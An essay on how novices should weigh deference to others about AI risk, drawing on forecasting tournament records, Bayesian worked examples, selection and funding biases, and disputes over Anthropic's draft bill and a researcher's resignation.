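Benson-Tilsen's *Dangers of deference* (September 2022) accepts that deferring often makes sense but lists many ways it goes wrong. The most familiar is double counting, where several people pass on one person's evidence as if each had found it independently. Groups whose members defer also tend to share the same mistakes and leave promising ideas unexplored. If a hundred newcomers ask the same three researchers which problem matters most, they may all end up working on a handful of problems.

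Borrowed opinions are also difficult to update. Someone who accepts another person's forecast that AI might automate most research by 2032, without working out the reasons for herself, will not know which new results should change her mind. Benson-Tilsen adds that followers may copy what a leader appears to believe in public, including things the leader said only for the sake of appearances.

These problems get worse when people don't realise that they are deferring. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (November 2025) describes how its author, who has mentored many newcomers to AI safety, often saw them ask established researchers what was important and what to work on. The author never found a way to make them see that they were adopting a consensus, or why this mattered.

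The defence of deference, much like Hardwig's, is that newcomers who checked everything for themselves would never get anything done. *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* argues that a healthy community would let people act on arguments without verifying every step, and would also let them say when a step doesn't convince them. One reader who replied to Benson-Tilsen thought that delegating one's beliefs was efficient and probably made them more accurate, provided one delegated to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians.

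Charity Entrepreneurship's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022) takes the middle position that people should defer less as they learn more. In one of its two imaginary examples, John has read one book on effective altruism and has a career elsewhere, so he sensibly gives to the charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities full time. In the other, Sally has spent several hundred hours studying the movement's debates and knows of unusual opportunities that most of its members have missed. She still defers to professional grantmakers, so her knowledge is wasted.

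This seems right about Sally, but her own choices wouldn't necessarily be more accurate than the grantmakers'. She is valuable to the group because she knows about opportunities that they don't, and she could tell them about these and still leave the final decision to them. Another reply to Benson-Tilsen makes a similar distinction for researchers. People who hope to make new discoveries should be especially wary of deferring on the subject they want to specialise in. They can still take a trusted colleague's advice about which questions are worth investigating, and then investigate them independently.

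Most evidence on how much people in these communities defer is anecdotal. The closest thing to a measurement is a small survey from October 2022, in which 91 users of two online forums named the people they deferred to most on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach certain levels of ability. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long report on the subject. Anyone could take part, and the survey didn't measure how much weight respondents gave to each person. Some may have claimed to think for themselves because it sounded better. The survey shows that some people deferred to the same few forecasters, but not how common this was or whether it made anyone less accurate.

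### Keeping two answers apart

A popular remedy is to report your independent impression as well as your final belief, so that others can see which part of your opinion is new.

Suppose Priya and Tom are considering whether AI will be able to do most AI research by 2030. Both start at even odds. Priya has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, so she reaches 80%. Tom has separate, weaker evidence with a ratio of 1.5, so his independent impression is 60%. Then he talks to Priya and sensibly combines her evidence with his. His odds become 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, and his final belief is 86%.

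A newcomer, Lena, asks both of them for their opinion. She also starts at even odds.

| What Lena hears | How she combines it | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Final beliefs: 80% from Priya and 86% from Tom | 4 × 6 = 24 to 1 | 96% |
| Independent impressions: 80% from Priya and 60% from Tom | 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1 | 86% |

In the first row, Lena has counted Priya's evidence twice, because Tom's 86% already includes it. She makes this mistake even though nobody has lied to her and Tom's belief was reasonable. If a third colleague with no evidence of his own repeats Tom's figure, and she treats that as independent too, her odds rise to 144 to 1, or more than 99%.

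If Lena could talk only to Tom, she would want to know his final belief, because it includes Priya's evidence. Tom should therefore give both numbers and say how he got from one to the other. *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends this, as well as saying where you heard an idea.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that people without views of their own should say whose forecast they are using, instead of just giving a date. One of its example answers is that the speaker has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust. In a more recent forum discussion, *broad timelines*, one participant gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development in under two and a half years, and a 50% chance in under five. They add that deferring to other experts doesn't push these estimates much later, so a reader can tell that the numbers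 are mostly their own.

The remedy is harder to apply than the example suggests. Tom may not know what he would have thought if he had never met Priya. Even his 60% might come from an article whose author had interviewed her, in which case Lena would still count some of Priya's evidence twice. She could find this out if Tom told her which article he had read.

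## Do the supposed better judges have the better record?

Lena took Priya's and Tom's numbers at face value because she had no idea how well either of them forecasts. Goldman thought a record of past answers may be the best evidence a novice can get about an expert. Researchers have scored hundreds of people's forecasts about AI, but the scores don't clearly show whom a novice should trust.

### Political experts and superforecasters

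Philip Tetlock, who had found that political experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers, later looked for people who could do better. In 2011, he and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting competition on geopolitical and economic questions, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Their team of online volunteers won easily and beat intelligence analysts, according to *Asking Better Questions* (2023).

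Tetlock and Mellers called the most accurate 2% of their volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. The pool had about 5,000 people, according to *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022), so about 100 would have qualified.

Competitions like this use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that the combined forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146, about a quarter lower than the 0.195 scored by those of regular forecasters. It also notes that superforecasters are a tiny fraction of the people who were keen enough to enter, and that experts word tournament questions carefully so that nobody can dispute the answer. Questions about AI risk are rarely that well defined.

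The victory over the analysts is also less impressive than it sounds. Critics point out that Tetlock and Mellers's team combined its forecasts with a refined algorithm, while the analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market with few trades. When both groups used prediction markets, they were about equally accurate.

### One judge, a few or all of them

Suppose a novice can see the past scores of fifty judges. She could follow the one with the best score, average all fifty, or average a few of the best. Mannes, Soll and Larrick compared these strategies in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), using simulations and 90 existing datasets. Following the top scorer and averaging everyone each did well in some settings and badly in others. Averaging about five judges with good recent records did well across a wide range.

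The reason is easiest to see with numbers. If you average k judges whose typical errors are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the error of the average has variance:

$$\frac{(1-r)\sum \sigma_i^2 + r\left(\sum \sigma_i\right)^2}{k^2}$$

Suppose that five of the fifty judges are good, with a typical error of 10, and the other 45 are ordinary, with a typical error of 15. The square root of the variance gives the typical error of each strategy:

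| Whom the novice averages | Typical error if errors are independent | Typical error if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One good judge | 10 | 10 |
| The five good judges | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Three good judges and two ordinary ones | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| All fifty | 2.1 | 8.1 |

If the judges' errors are independent, the novice should listen to all 50, even though 45 of them are mediocre. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few judges. The 45 mediocre judges then add little except their larger errors, so the novice does better by listening only to the five good ones.

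The third row shows what happens if the record is misleading. A novice who tries to pick the five good judges but includes two ordinary ones by mistake does barely better than if she had averaged all fifty. A select crowd is therefore worth using when judges differ in skill, share many of their errors, and have answered enough questions for their scores to show who is good.

### A tournament about the end of the world

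The main test of this kind on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could debate and revise again. This order recorded people's first estimates before anyone could influence them, which was a sensible precaution given what Lorenz and colleagues saw in Zurich.

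The organisers offered prize money for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that helped other people forecast better. But many questions were about 2050 or 2100, too far off to wait for the outcomes before paying. Hadshar explains in a summary written with the institute that the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those with the most accurate predictions of the others' answers got the best scores.

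People with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk. This doesn't clearly favour the optimists, because the superforecasters scored higher only by being better at predicting one another. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may simply know one another's opinions, since they are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts. A more basic weakness of reciprocal scoring is that, in an information cascade, someone who knows exactly what everyone believes would get an excellent score even if everyone is wrong.

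The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion barely moved either side. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, particularly on distant questions where they did not risk embarrassment.

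Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also offered more mundane explanations for why participants didn't agree. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the participants' failure to agree through slow written comments doesn't show that people like these would never agree.

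### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily have been chance.

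The superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have fallen at about the 3rd percentile of participants. This is good evidence for deference, at least on questions like these, because a novice would probably have done much better by adopting the forecasts of a superforecaster or an expert than by relying on her own.

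However, the novice could have done just as well by assuming that current trends would continue. Individual forecasters did not beat that rule, or a rule that nothing would change. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. The novice therefore had much more to gain from combining forecasts than from choosing the right kind of forecaster, although even the median did not beat the trend rule.

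The forecasts about AI were much less accurate. Three of the questions asked about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

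| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts underestimated it less. In fairness, both groups had to submit their final forecasts by the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

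The likelihood ratio shows how much this should raise a novice's trust in the experts. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three results are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. All four results had much the same cause, since the language models of those years improved faster than almost anyone expected. If we treat them as a single surprise and take a typical ratio, the evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, which would give about 65 to 1.

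The climate questions give another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Perhaps the AI experts saw something the superforecasters missed, or perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of their own technology and those in AI happened to be right.

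### Why short-run accuracy didn't settle the long-run dispute

The institute also checked whether the participants with better scores held different views about long-term risks, and they didn't. The correlations were all close to zero, and none were statistically significant. A novice who wanted to know the chance of an AI catastrophe could have averaged only the most accurate participants' forecasts, but she would have had no reason to expect a very different answer from averaging everyone's.

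This shows only that accurate and inaccurate short-run forecasters had similar opinions about the distant future. To find out whether short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasting, we would need to know who was right about 2100.

The test was also fairly weak. Suppose that half the variation in scores on the 38 questions was luck, and that more skilled forecasters were slightly less worried about AI, with a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and low estimates of AI risk. The luck would shrink the observed correlation to about 0.14, which would not be statistically significant with 169 participants.

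More answers will not necessarily fix this, because people who disagree about catastrophe often agree about next year. Tournament participants agreed considerably more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, and Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. If an optimist and a pessimist both give a 70% chance that AI will pass some test next year, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.7 = 1 if it passes and 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 if it fails, so the result doesn't help a novice decide which of them to trust on extinction.

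### How forecasters did on 2025

A more recent record comes from a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran around the start of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, published the results with the organisers a year later. The 421 respondents came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Many were at an early stage of an AI career, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Here is how their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compared with the results on five benchmarks:

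| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

This is much better than the tournament's forecasts on AI, but the task was also easier, because the respondents had to look only a year ahead and had seen two more years of rapid progress. Some of the accuracy was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored far higher on FrontierMath than any earlier system. Respondents who answered before the announcement forecast too low a score, and those who answered afterwards forecast one slightly too high, so the overall median was almost exactly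 right.

The same people did worse at predicting what AI would do outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2%, about three times the real figure.

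Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. This suggests that people who are well calibrated about benchmark scores can still be overconfident about the economy.

The survey also compared respondents who expected AI to outperform people at every job by 2030 with those who thought it would take longer. The second group did slightly better on the benchmarks, but a gap that size would appear about 39% of the time by chance, so short-run accuracy again favoured neither view of the longer run. Ajeya Cotra, whom forum users had named in 2022 as one of the people they most deferred to on AI timelines, came third out of the 421, which is some evidence that people choose their authorities well.

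The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts and superforecasters as AI develops. In 2026, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. If so, bad timing doesn't fully explain the experts' mistake in 2022.

### Should anyone defer to superforecasters about AI?

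Some people in AI safety conclude that superforecasters' opinions on AI should hardly change anyone's mind. They argue that people should defer only to those with a good record on the subject in question, and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Mathematicians deserve trust about mathematics because their field selects people for getting checkable answers right. Winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament is a weaker qualification and in a different subject.

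Critics also complain that superforecasters don't know the arguments for AI risk. One former employee of a forecasting platform often asked professional forecasters about the subject and found that many had barely heard the arguments and weren't interested in hearing them. Other forecasters rely on the fact that new technologies have never wiped out humanity. Their critics reply that a machine more intelligent than people would be more like a new species than a new technology, so the record of inventions is the wrong comparison.

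A defender of superforecasters pointed out that there is something circular about dismissing them because they reject arguments you find convincing. Doing so assumes the answer to the question on which you wanted a second opinion. The benchmark record doesn't have this problem, because the scores don't depend on anyone's view of the arguments.

But predicting benchmark scores is different from predicting catastrophes. The risk from AI also depends on how companies and governments behave, and nobody has a proven record of predicting all of this. A person could be badly wrong about mathematics scores and still be right that societies adapt to new dangers.

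One commentator imagined a scale with chess at one end and geopolitics at the other. A grandmaster will find a better move than any superforecaster, while superforecasters have often done well on wars and elections. Benchmark forecasts seem nearer the chess end, but it is unclear where AI risk lies.

Good forecasters also disagree with each other about AI. One reader of the institute's announcement looked at the forecasters the blogger Scott Alexander had identified as consistently strong in his contests. Most of them put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does, including a team called Samotsvety and the combined forecasts of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The reader admitted that the sample was very small. Still, a novice who says that "the superforecasters" are relaxed about AI is describing one group's median, and other people with excellent records disagree.

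### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Few people on either side of the AI debate have left as long a public record as Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2022, when Yudkowsky was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, Ben Garfinkel examined some of his earlier predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

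His main examples were these:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would arrive by 2010, and expected it to cause extinction unless superintelligent AI came first.
- In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with some new insights building such a system, the "brain in a box in a basement". Since then, progress has depended on enormous amounts of data and computing power.

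Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these cases and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. This is a serious limitation, because how bad three failures are depends on whether they came from four predictions or forty. Garfinkel later accepted that he should have explained how he chose the examples and supported his conclusion about how much to defer better. He still thought the examples showed a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He rejected the excuse that the nanotechnology forecast was a youthful mistake, because few 20-year-olds devote years of their career to preventing an extinction they expect within a decade.

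A critic replied that nobody explores a new subject without making mistakes, and that most people with cleaner records had never made a bold claim. Yudkowsky had helped raise the alarm about AI long before most researchers took it seriously, and many people had since moved towards his view. On this account, a novice should allow for his overconfidence but still defer to him about which ideas deserve attention, and should worry less about his exact probabilities.

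The critic also noticed a bias in how people judge public track records. Some thinkers state their independent impressions, while others first adjust their views towards the consensus. The second group will look more accurate, even if its members contributed nothing of their own. Novices who defer only to that group will ignore the people who supplied the ideas.

Garfinkel answered that the first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may even have been early because they believe things on too little evidence. The exact probability also matters for decisions. Another commenter gave the example of a charity choosing between work on AI and work on preventing pandemics. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction by pandemic makes a difference in only one case in 10,000, but if the chance is below 50%, it makes a difference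 in more than half of cases.

A simple calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a pioneer makes ten bold and unrelated predictions, each of which everyone else considers 1% likely, and two of them come true. If the pioneer gave each one a 20% chance, the record favours the pioneer over everyone else by:

$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.01}\right)^2 \times \left(\frac{0.80}{0.99}\right)^8 \approx 73$$

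In that case, eight failures out of ten are no reason to stop listening. But if the pioneer gave each prediction a 90% chance, the same ten outcomes favour everyone else's forecasts over the pioneer's by more than 11,000 to 1. The critic is right that a list of failures can't show that a person isn't worth hearing. But it also matters how sure the person was, as Garfinkel argues, and in 2022 Yudkowsky was almost completely sure.

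### From near questions to distant ones

Shortly before the 2022 tournament, Tetlock himself wrote with Karger and Atanasov that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to questions about extinction, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for long-run ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, their paper, also proposes improvements. Superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions up to about two years ahead. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser found too little good data to tell whether such skill lasts over longer periods.

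Forecasters' records on short-term questions can still help a novice judge part of a long-term one. The chance that AI causes extinction depends on when very capable systems arrive and on what happens once they do. Superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, so a novice has good reason to expect such systems sooner than they did. She has much less reason to reject their view of what would happen after the systems arrive.

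The institute separated these two parts in a survey after the tournament. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Even on that assumption, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and AI experts at 6%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how dangerous such systems would be, which benchmark scores cannot settle.

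A person's record can also show how far to trust their confidence. If their near-certain predictions often fail, a listener should move their long-range estimates away from 0 and 100 percent. This applies equally to a forecaster who gave AI almost no chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025 and to one who expected nanotechnology to end the world by 2010.

The next large set of tournament answers is due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts, and a novice undecided between the two groups should become 90% confident that the experts are the better judges of AI progress. If he doesn't, the ratio will be 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09, in favour of the superforecasters, and she should become 52% confident in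 them.

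## Do selection and self-interest bias those who know most about AI risk?

AI experts rated human extinction as much more likely than superforecasters did, even when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive. The experts may know something that the superforecasters don't. But some of them may have become experts on AI because they were already worried about it, in which case their worry is weaker evidence for a novice than it seems.

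### Who chooses to study AI risk?

People who believe AI is dangerous are likelier to study its dangers, and people who believe it is safe or beneficial are likelier to build it. Suppose that 10,000 computer science graduates are choosing careers, and that 20% of them already suspect, before studying the question, that AI could be catastrophic:

| | Worried beforehand | Not worried beforehand | Share worried |
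|---|---|---|---|
| All graduates | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Those who join safety research | 200 | 20 | 91% |
| Those who join companies to build AI | 20 | 800 | 2% |

Each group is nearly unanimous, though nobody has learned anything about AI risk. The level of agreement in each group would be the same whether AI was dangerous or harmless, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either view.

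Suppose that over ten years, a quarter of the safety researchers who began with the wrong belief change their minds. If AI is dangerous, 5 of the 20 sceptics become worried and the worried share rises to 93%. If AI is harmless, 50 of the 200 worried researchers stop worrying and the share falls to 68%. We could easily tell these cases apart with a survey. But people who stop worrying about AI have little reason to keep studying its dangers. If those 50 find other jobs, 150 of the remaining 170 researchers are still worried, which is 88%. About nine in ten of the researchers surveyed would then be worried in either case, and the best evidence about which case is true would come from the people who had left.

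A novice can partly correct for such bias by giving more weight to opinions she couldn't have predicted from the speaker's job. Hinton spent his career building neural networks, so selection into safety research can't explain his alarm. LeCun's calm is closer to what we would expect from someone who builds AI systems. Hinton's opinion is therefore better evidence on this ground alone, although journalists are also more likely to seek out a pioneer who has turned against his own field.

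Real groups don't divide as neatly as the ones in the table. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the open letter in July, so at least some builders are worried. The companies also attract different people. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Aos 27 anos, ele trabalhou no ChatGPT e no Claude* (2026). If many of his colleagues joined for the same reason, their agreement that AI is dangerous is weaker evidence than it would be at a company that worried people avoid.

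### What funding does to conclusions

Selection can bias a group even if none of its members has anything to gain. Self-interest is a separate problem, and it can bias people who are being honest. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire. She has a financial reason to testify strongly in each trial, because her reputation as a defence witness depends on it, and that incentive may influence what she sincerely believes.

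In the study of cancer drugs that Goldman cites, 38% of conclusions were unfavourable under nonprofit sponsors and 5% under drug companies, which suggests how large such effects could be. Suppose, for simplicity, that both groups tested equally good drugs and that the nonprofits' studies were always right. Then 38 drugs in every 100 deserved an unfavourable conclusion, and the companies' studies gave one to only 5 of them. A reader who learned that a company's conclusion was not unfavourable should raise their confidence in the drug only from 62% to 65%, while an unfavourable conclusion from the company would be decisive.

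The gap may have a more innocent explanation, though. Companies may mostly fund studies of drugs that already look promising, which would be another case of selection. To separate the two explanations in AI, company-funded and independent researchers could examine the same system and report separately.

Safety researchers have interests too. A nonprofit that studies AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money if everyone believed there was no danger. Goldman warns that a research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding, especially when it talks to outsiders. Researchers who build AI and researchers who fear it both benefit if the public thinks AI will soon be extremely powerful, so a novice shouldn't give their agreement on that point too much weight.

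### Hype, capture and reassurance

In 2026, people on each side of the debate accused the other of serving its own interests. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, claimed in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts with approval. Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. For example, a large AI company might welcome expensive tests that its smaller rivals could not afford. In August 2026, Sacks called one proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue driving licences in America. He had accepted in May 2025 that losing control of a superintelligent AI was a legitimate worry, but he complained that Anthropic exaggerated it.

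Stoller (2026) similarly argues, in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. Other sceptics think the companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which appeared when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Wilcox (2026) in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece that repeats the charge of regulatory capture.

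The opposite accusation is that people who play down the risk do so to protect profits. A column in the Los Angeles Times, *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*, argues that President Trump dismisses the danger partly because AI is propping up the American economy and nervous investors could bring down the stock market. Exame reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called predictions like Coxon's "completely false". Nvidia would presumably sell fewer chips if governments slowed AI down.

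All of these people could have the motives their critics allege, and AI could still be either dangerous or safe. A novice learns almost nothing from a speaker who is about equally likely to say the same thing whether or not the danger is real. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, and a company would issue a warning with probability 0.6 when the danger is real and 0.5 when it isn't. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises her estimate to about 12%. If she instead hears reassurance from a chip maker that would offer it with probability 0.8 when the danger is real and 0.9 when it isn't, her estimate falls from 10% to about 9%.

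What a company asks for in law says more about its motives than its speeches do, and in October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* sets out the terms:

- The government could block a model only if it foreseeably and imminently threatened to kill or severely injure more than 50 people, or to do over $1 billion of damage.
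- The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could halt it independently.
- AI companies could pay their own auditors, as long as the pay did not depend on the results.
- Federal law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents.

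Officials would have to go to court to stop anything, so this looks very little like Sacks's queue for approval. It better fits the simpler suspicion that Anthropic wanted rules it could easily comply with. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft read like business interests winning out over safety concerns, and judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI agreed that it was weaker but called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done. In June, Anthropic had said that states should keep full authority to legislate without a strong federal law in place.

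Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that parts could be improved. Mowshowitz quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate, because a first draft tends to set the terms of later bargaining. That is a reasonable criticism of the company's lobbying, but people who feared their own product and still wanted to sell it might well have written the same bill. A novice therefore can't tell from the draft whether Anthropic's warnings are sincere, let alone whether they are true.

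### When a warning costs the speaker something

A warning may be more persuasive if the speaker gives something up to make it. Suppose an employee would resign in protest with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. His resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises a novice's probability that the danger is real from 10% to 40%.

A penalty for issuing a warning makes the warning stronger evidence only if it discourages false warnings more than true ones. If a penalty made a company ten times less likely to issue its warning, whether the warning was true or false, the probabilities would fall from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.06 and 0.05, and the ratio would still be 1.2. Penalties plausibly do discourage false warnings more, because people are less willing to suffer for a claim they don't believe.

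Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any of them would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. But he had worked there for only four months, and he still owns equity in OpenAI. That equity may lose value if his warning leads to strict regulation, or gain value if the sceptics are right that talk of doom excites investors. Giving up the shares is therefore good evidence that he wasn't advertising Anthropic, but weaker evidence that he had no financial interest at all.

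Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate against the pressure of competition, not fake. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that a company racing its rivals would have to cut corners. He has also said that the risk of present models taking control is minimal. His warning is therefore mostly a forecast, and what he gave up by quitting does not show that he is good at forecasting.

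People have died for religions that cannot all be true, so sacrificing for a belief doesn't show that it is accurate. Even if resigning proved beyond doubt that Coxon believes what he says, a novice would still need to know how often researchers in his position come to believe such things when they are false. If 30% of them would believe it when the danger is real and 20% when it isn't, his sincere belief has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. No sacrifice could raise that ratio, because giving up more shares would make his sincerity more certain without improving his judgement.

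One resignation is also weak evidence when many people could have resigned. Suppose AI is harmless, the leading companies employ 5,000 researchers in total, and each researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming wrongly alarmed and quitting in a given year. The chance that at least one quits is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. Newspapers will report on that one and ignore the thousands who stayed. The number of people who resign over safety each year, and whether it is growing faster than the workforce, would be more informative.

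Coxon's critics focused on his publicity. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, noted that the Wall Street Journal's story appeared about 18 minutes before his own announcement. It also claimed that some of the first people to share his post worked for groups with funding from a philanthropic vehicle associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, but conceded that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, later reported that a communications firm had helped arrange Coxon's media appearances, although he had told Fox News he had not worked with third parties on his campaign. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All' Worked With PR*, neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded, and the Pirate Wires report did not dispute what he had said about AI.

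Honest people can hire publicists, but if Coxon's denial was false, listeners have less reason to trust him on things they can't check, such as his claim that executives are more frightened in private than in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic, gave that claim some support. He wrote publicly that Coxon was right, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". It is harder to see how Anthropic gains from that admission by a senior scientist than from his extinction estimate, which might conceivably impress investors.

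### What the companies know

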